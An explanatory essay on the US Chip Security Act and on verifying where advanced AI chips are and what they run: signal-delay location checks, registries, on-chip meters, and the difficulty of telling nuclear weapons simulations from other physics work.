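Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip, and every computer containing one, before export. Licence holders would have had to report to the department any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The department could also have kept a record of each exported chip's location and user.

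The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the changes are clear from the wording.

| Requirement | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
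|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |

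If the president signed the House version in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030.

The House version also lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, and it needs to use only one. It could use inspections or stock counts at the buyer's site, statements from companies, or signals from the chip. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website already contained these options. In that draft, only a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could certify that all its chips were accounted for, and it had to show that it kept continuous control of them. That option would suit an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, but not a local reseller.

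Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". Nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits, because someone who knows the date can move incriminating items beforehand. A company that knew the date could bring back chips it had lent out in time to be counted.

The Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, because Congress had not yet passed the annual defence bill that was due to include it. Eastland reported that the bill's text could appear within days. The report described the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the negotiators appear to have kept the choice of methods.

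### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, the company didn't answer *MIT Technology Review*'s questions, and Foster wants the bill to pass. His account would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's later actions support it.

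In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for data centres to monitor their chips' power use, workload and errors. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the software can also estimate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for "neocloud" providers, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers could then verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips at the time of the announcement. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

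The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced senators' questions about smuggling. A Reuters story carried by The Standard called the company's new openness to export limits "a notable shift". Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement doesn't apply to universities, server makers or the small resellers that supplied China's nuclear weapons academy.

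Simple location checks can therefore no longer fairly be called "untested", but "potentially infeasible" may still be a fair description of a system that has to cover every exported chip and resist a determined smuggler. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence can confirm cryptographically that nobody has altered a chip's configuration, but only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the older H200. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, is probably too weak to stop someone from using an outdated version to avoid a check added in a newer one.

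Opponents also argue that tracking would make chips less secure. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that attackers could exploit the added functions to compromise systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design. Nvidia says its software only reads data and can't change a computer's settings, and it has published the code so that others can check this. A function that could disable a chip remotely would be a far more attractive target. The 2025 Senate bill required officials to study new vulnerabilities before adopting stronger mechanisms, but not before the location checks due in the first 180 days.

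Another objection is commercial. In 1998 Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 rules, predicts the same result for chips. It cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

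The satellite case is a warning, since buyers dislike foreign controls on equipment they own. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they describe sales inside China, where American companies can't sell their best chips. They show what a ban on sales may lead to, whereas tracking might make officials more willing to approve exports elsewhere, which was one of the bill's stated aims.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

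The usual proposal for locating chips gives each advanced chip a unique cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. Chip makers could add the method to existing chips with a firmware update, plus software to handle the messages.

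Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend and network equipment takes time to pass messages on. If such delays took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, for example, the signal travelled for 3 milliseconds each way, along 600 km of cable. The server can't measure these delays separately, so the response time shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km.

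A cautious inspector would use a larger limit, because radio signals and some newer kinds of fibre carry messages at close to 300,000 km per second. At that speed, a chip that replies in the same 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

| Round trip (milliseconds) | Farthest the chip can be, ordinary fibre | Farthest the chip can be, speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 150 km |
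| 5 | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Singapore is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland, whichever signal speed the inspector assumes. But if a data centre is 100 km from a restricted border, even a server next door to it must get an answer within 1 millisecond to rule out a chip across the border, or within about 0.7 milliseconds if the inspector cautiously assumes a faster signal. A slightly slow network would then make an honest owner fail the test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives border areas as an example of where unusually high accuracy would be needed.

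Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart, and the delays put the chip within 1,000 km of one and 800 km of the other. The chip must then be where circles with those radii around the servers overlap, an area about 300 km wide and nearly 1,000 km long. That is often small enough to identify the country, but not the building.

A cheat can make the answer arrive later but not earlier. If a smuggler kept the chip in China and relayed its messages through a computer in Singapore, the extra distance would add to the delay. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, since a busy network can also slow the answer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield considers delay harder to fake than a satellite position, a tracking tag or an internet address.

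The best attack would be to copy the secret key out of the chip, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer in the chip's place. This would probably require specialised equipment and skill, which a government laboratory is more likely to have than a smuggler.

A weapons laboratory has the easier option of never connecting the chip. The United States keeps its own classified computers off outside networks, and China's academy presumably does the same. Officials would learn that a chip had stopped reporting and who had it last, which could lead them to the reseller, but they would not learn where it was. They would also have to distinguish stolen chips from broken or stored ones. If 2% of 100,000 chips stopped reporting in a year for ordinary reasons, officials would have 2,000 to explain, more than the 1,600 H200s that would match the original Tianhe-2.

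Location checks also can't show who is logged in. A chip that is lawfully in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

### Registries, licences and reports from data centres

Several researchers want to build these checks into an international agreement. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT and an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA. The states that make advanced chips would track them in a registry, and auditors would compare it with the chips they find on site. The states could later require chips to have features such as location verification.

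Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and 100 of them are missing. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips picked at random from the list has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. This works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will choose. It also can't reveal chips that were never on the list, which would include Chinese-made chips unless China took part.

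The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a record of American chips but wouldn't require it to. Rehman thinks it should, because the record could later help verify a treaty.

Some proposals would also require a chip to have permission to run. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence, which would be verified before a chip could connect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues in which a chip would stop after a set number of operations.

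Against a secret laboratory, an expiring licence would be more useful than location checks, because a disconnected chip that only has to report its position can go on calculating for years, while one that needs a fresh licence will eventually stop. Belfield expects that the threat of a remote switch-off would discourage diversion. However, every buyer would have to trust whoever issues the licences. A government might accept this for a commercial data centre, but few would accept it for a weather service or an armed force, because a foreign power could shut the machine down in a crisis.

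Belfield also suggests exporting chips with limited networking to countries that wouldn't get the normal version. This would hamper large physics simulations as well as AI training, because chips sharing a simulation constantly exchange results. But it would do little to stop a laboratory from running many small simulations, each on a single chip.

Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips each customer used and for how many hours, and often the power and network traffic. Inspectors could use these records, and Ansari thinks reporting based on them is possible today. He thinks identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out, need some engineering and coordination, because a customer refused by one company can spread the work among others. Neither measure covers computers that organisations own themselves, as weapons laboratories do.

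Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms of this kind and rated how ready they were. The table lists some of the main ones, with location ratings from the other two papers.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Usable now (Ansari) |
| Electricity monitoring | Large computing sites and their rough scale | Usable now for rough detection (Ansari) |
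| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting | Near term (Ansari) |
| Location by signal delay | The region a chip is in | Highly feasible, 2 to 4 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*); prototype exists (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) |
| Meter inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research (Ansari) |
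| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Whether the developer kept to agreed limits | Among the least mature (Ansari) |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Location verification has developed faster than the 2025 estimate implied, since Nvidia put a version into service within about a year and a half. But that version relies on cooperative customers, and a treaty would have to deal with governments that might cheat.

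Meters built into a chip are difficult to secure. Nvidia's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and memory accesses, but its designers added these counters to help find faults, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to alter them. Another design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A third option is a separate processor, housed in a sealed enclosure, that inspects every instruction and all data entering or leaving the chip. Nobody has yet established how much this would slow the chip down.

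Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had started when he wrote, in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and the mid-2030s, by which time China may be making many more chips of its own.

A meter designed for AI would also be a poor way to detect weapons work. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most closely regulated models at 10^25 operations. El Capitan, running for 30 days at the full speed measured for its ranking, would perform about 4.7 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. At 1% efficiency, which is more typical of some physics codes, it would perform about 5 × 10^22. A laboratory could therefore run its largest weapons simulations for a month without reaching the threshold.

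### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

In a treaty on AI, advanced chips would have the role that uranium and plutonium have in the NPT. Ansari lists three properties that make computing power suitable for control. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can withhold chips, and inspectors can count operations. Chip production also depends on a few companies, much as uranium enrichment depends on a few kinds of specialised plant.

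Ansari also thinks chip makers should adopt the IAEA's standard of protection. The agency's seals can be breakable as long as an inspector can tell when someone has broken one. Similarly, a chip's meter could be good enough if nobody could alter it without leaving traces. This standard is sensible for chips that inspectors can visit, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips, because inspectors won't see them again.

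The comparison between chips and fissile material is much weaker for nuclear simulation than for AI. Training a leading AI model requires large numbers of chips, just as building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, but a state can design a simple bomb without large numbers of chips. Chip controls can therefore only make it harder for a government to improve its weapons or to trust them without a test.

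Accounting for chips also reveals less than accounting for nuclear material. If someone takes plutonium from a store to make a bomb, the store will still be short of plutonium at the next count. A computer can run a weapons code for a month and then return to weather forecasting with every chip still in place, so counting the chips would not reveal the weapons work.

A chip that was among the fastest in the world in 2017 is now ordinary, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1970. Whoever ran a registry of chips would have to keep revising which ones belonged in it, as American officials had to revise their speed limits for computer exports in the 1990s.

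Inspecting computers for nuclear weapons codes would also matter only in countries that have promised not to run them, as Iran did in 2015. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states may lawfully simulate their weapons, so an inspector who found such a code on El Capitan or at China's academy would not have found a violation.

### Telling a weapons code from other physics

Inspectors under the Iran deal had no way to recognise a banned calculation from outside. At best, they could have looked for documents and interviewed people. Newer chips record far more about their own activity, which may make it possible to identify a program from its pattern of work without reading the program or its data.

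Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers used data on power consumption, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. A high share of multiply-add operations among all instructions is another useful sign of AI work. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects several of these measurements, although its purpose is to help owners find faults and idle chips.

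Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work. Monitoring electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives that method's false alarm rate.

The 95% figure also measures performance on an easier task than the one a nuclear inspector would face. AI training differs from physics simulation in its arithmetic, memory use and precision, whereas a weapons code and an astrophysics code share much of their mathematics. No accuracy figure for AI training can show how often a classifier would confuse those two codes.

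Each of the available signals runs into this problem:

- **Precision.** Heavy use of 64-bit numbers points to physics instead of AI, but weather, astrophysics, fusion and weapons codes all use them. Methods that replace 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers, such as Barad's, would weaken even this signal.
- **Memory traffic.** A program that spends most of its time fetching numbers is probably simulating something on a grid. The pattern may reveal the grid's size and type, but not whether it represents a star, a fuel capsule or a warhead.
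- **Job records.** Hundreds of similar runs with slightly different inputs suggest that scientists are estimating uncertainty. Weapons laboratories do this, but so do weather services, and so does Livermore's fusion project when it varies the design of fuel capsules.

Fusion research would be the hardest to distinguish from weapons work. Livermore runs fusion problems on its newest code, so the same program can serve both open research and classified work. The difference would be mainly in the input data, which describe the simulated object. An inspector would therefore need to see the inputs, which a weapons laboratory, and often a company or a fusion researcher, would most want to keep private.

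Even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because weapons calculations would be rare. Suppose a national computing centre runs 10,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are weapons calculations. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 9 or 10 correct warnings and about 500 false ones. Inspectors would have to investigate about 50 falsely flagged jobs for each weapons calculation, and would have difficulty clearing any of them without seeing the inputs.

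Developers would also need examples of secret weapons codes to train such a classifier. A nuclear-weapon state could train one in secret and give inspectors only the finished tool, but other governments couldn't check that it worked, or that it hadn't been designed to flag their civilian research. Experts might also extract information about the codes from the tool. The IAEA employs staff from many countries, and giving them this information could conflict with the nuclear powers' promise not to help others acquire weapons.

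Another approach would be to check that a computer runs only approved programs, so inspectors would not have to recognise forbidden ones. Many modern processors have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. The statement includes a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program file that changes if anyone alters the file. A weather service could register its forecasting program, and inspectors could then check that the same fingerprint appeared every day without seeing the code. This resembles the usage logs on India's Cray in the 1980s, except that the chip would sign the record, making it harder for the operator to forge.

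This could work for a weather service that runs a few programs and rarely changes them, but it would suit a university badly because its scientists write and alter programs all the time. It also can't show what a general physics code is simulating, because the code would have the same fingerprint whether the inputs described a fuel capsule or a warhead. Fingerprints of the inputs could show that someone had changed them, but not what they represented. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed whether these environments can reliably confirm what data a chip is processing as an unanswered question.

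The 2025 Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" within a year and judge how easily someone could defeat them. For nuclear simulation, such methods would be most useful where a government has already declared its computers and projects. If signed records showed that a fusion group had used ten times the computing time its two declared projects needed, inspectors would have a reason to interview the group, even if the records couldn't show what it calculated.
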